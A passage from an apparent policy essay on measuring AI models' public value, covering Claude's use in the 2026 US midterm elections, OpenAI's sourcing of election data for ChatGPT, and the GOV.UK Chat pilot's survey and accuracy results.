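Election-related use of Claude rose sharply by polling day. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American conversations on Claude's website and app that day concerned elections or voting. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide in less prominent contests, such as judicial elections and ballot measures.

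The test for Innovating for the Public Good covered the closest races for Congress and governor, where voters have many other sources. An assistant could have more influence on a judicial election that no newspaper covers, and it would have less reliable material to draw on. Auditors measuring the effect on democracy should therefore include such elections, even though checking the answers takes more work. They would also need usage data from the other companies, since Claude's users may differ from ChatGPT's.

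For questions with a definite answer, a company can have its assistant show information from an outside source instead of relying on the model's own text. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes plans for ChatGPT to display voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit, and live vote counts from the Associated Press. This works like a constraint in a recommender, because no other goal can outweigh it on the questions it covers. It doesn't help with questions that have no definite answer, such as which candidate has the better housing policy.

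### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat is an experimental assistant from the Government Digital Service, which runs the British government's website. The software searches the site for pages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which uses them as its source to write the answer. People can ask, for example, what they need to do to set up a business, without knowing which department is responsible.

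The service reported the results of its first pilot in January 2024. It had invited 1,000 people to try the assistant. Among those who answered a survey, nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. Specialists separately checked the answers and found that their accuracy fell short of the standard GOV.UK requires. A few contained hallucinations, or statements the model had made up. The service kept the assistant in limited trials instead of opening it to everyone.

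OpenAI faced a similar choice in April 2025, when user ratings were good but experts had doubts, and it went ahead. Waiting was less risky for the Government Digital Service, which had no customers to lose to a rival. It also had a clearer standard, because a specialist can check each answer against the official guidance it is based on, whereas OpenAI's testers had little more than a feeling that something was wrong.

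Coverage is also a meaningful measure again because the set of pages is closed. If the assistant never uses half of the guidance on disability benefits, its developers can find out and ask why. The government writes both the guidance and the assistant's instructions, so outsiders can compare the two if the government publishes the instructions.

Usefulness and satisfaction are still outputs in Mark Moore's sense. The outcome that matters is whether someone claims the right benefit or registers a business correctly, which the department concerned could check weeks later. A drop in telephone calls may not show that an assistant is working, because calls would fall if people gave up as well as if they got what they needed. To tell the difference, the government could give a random half of visitors access to the assistant and compare how many people in each half complete their claim.
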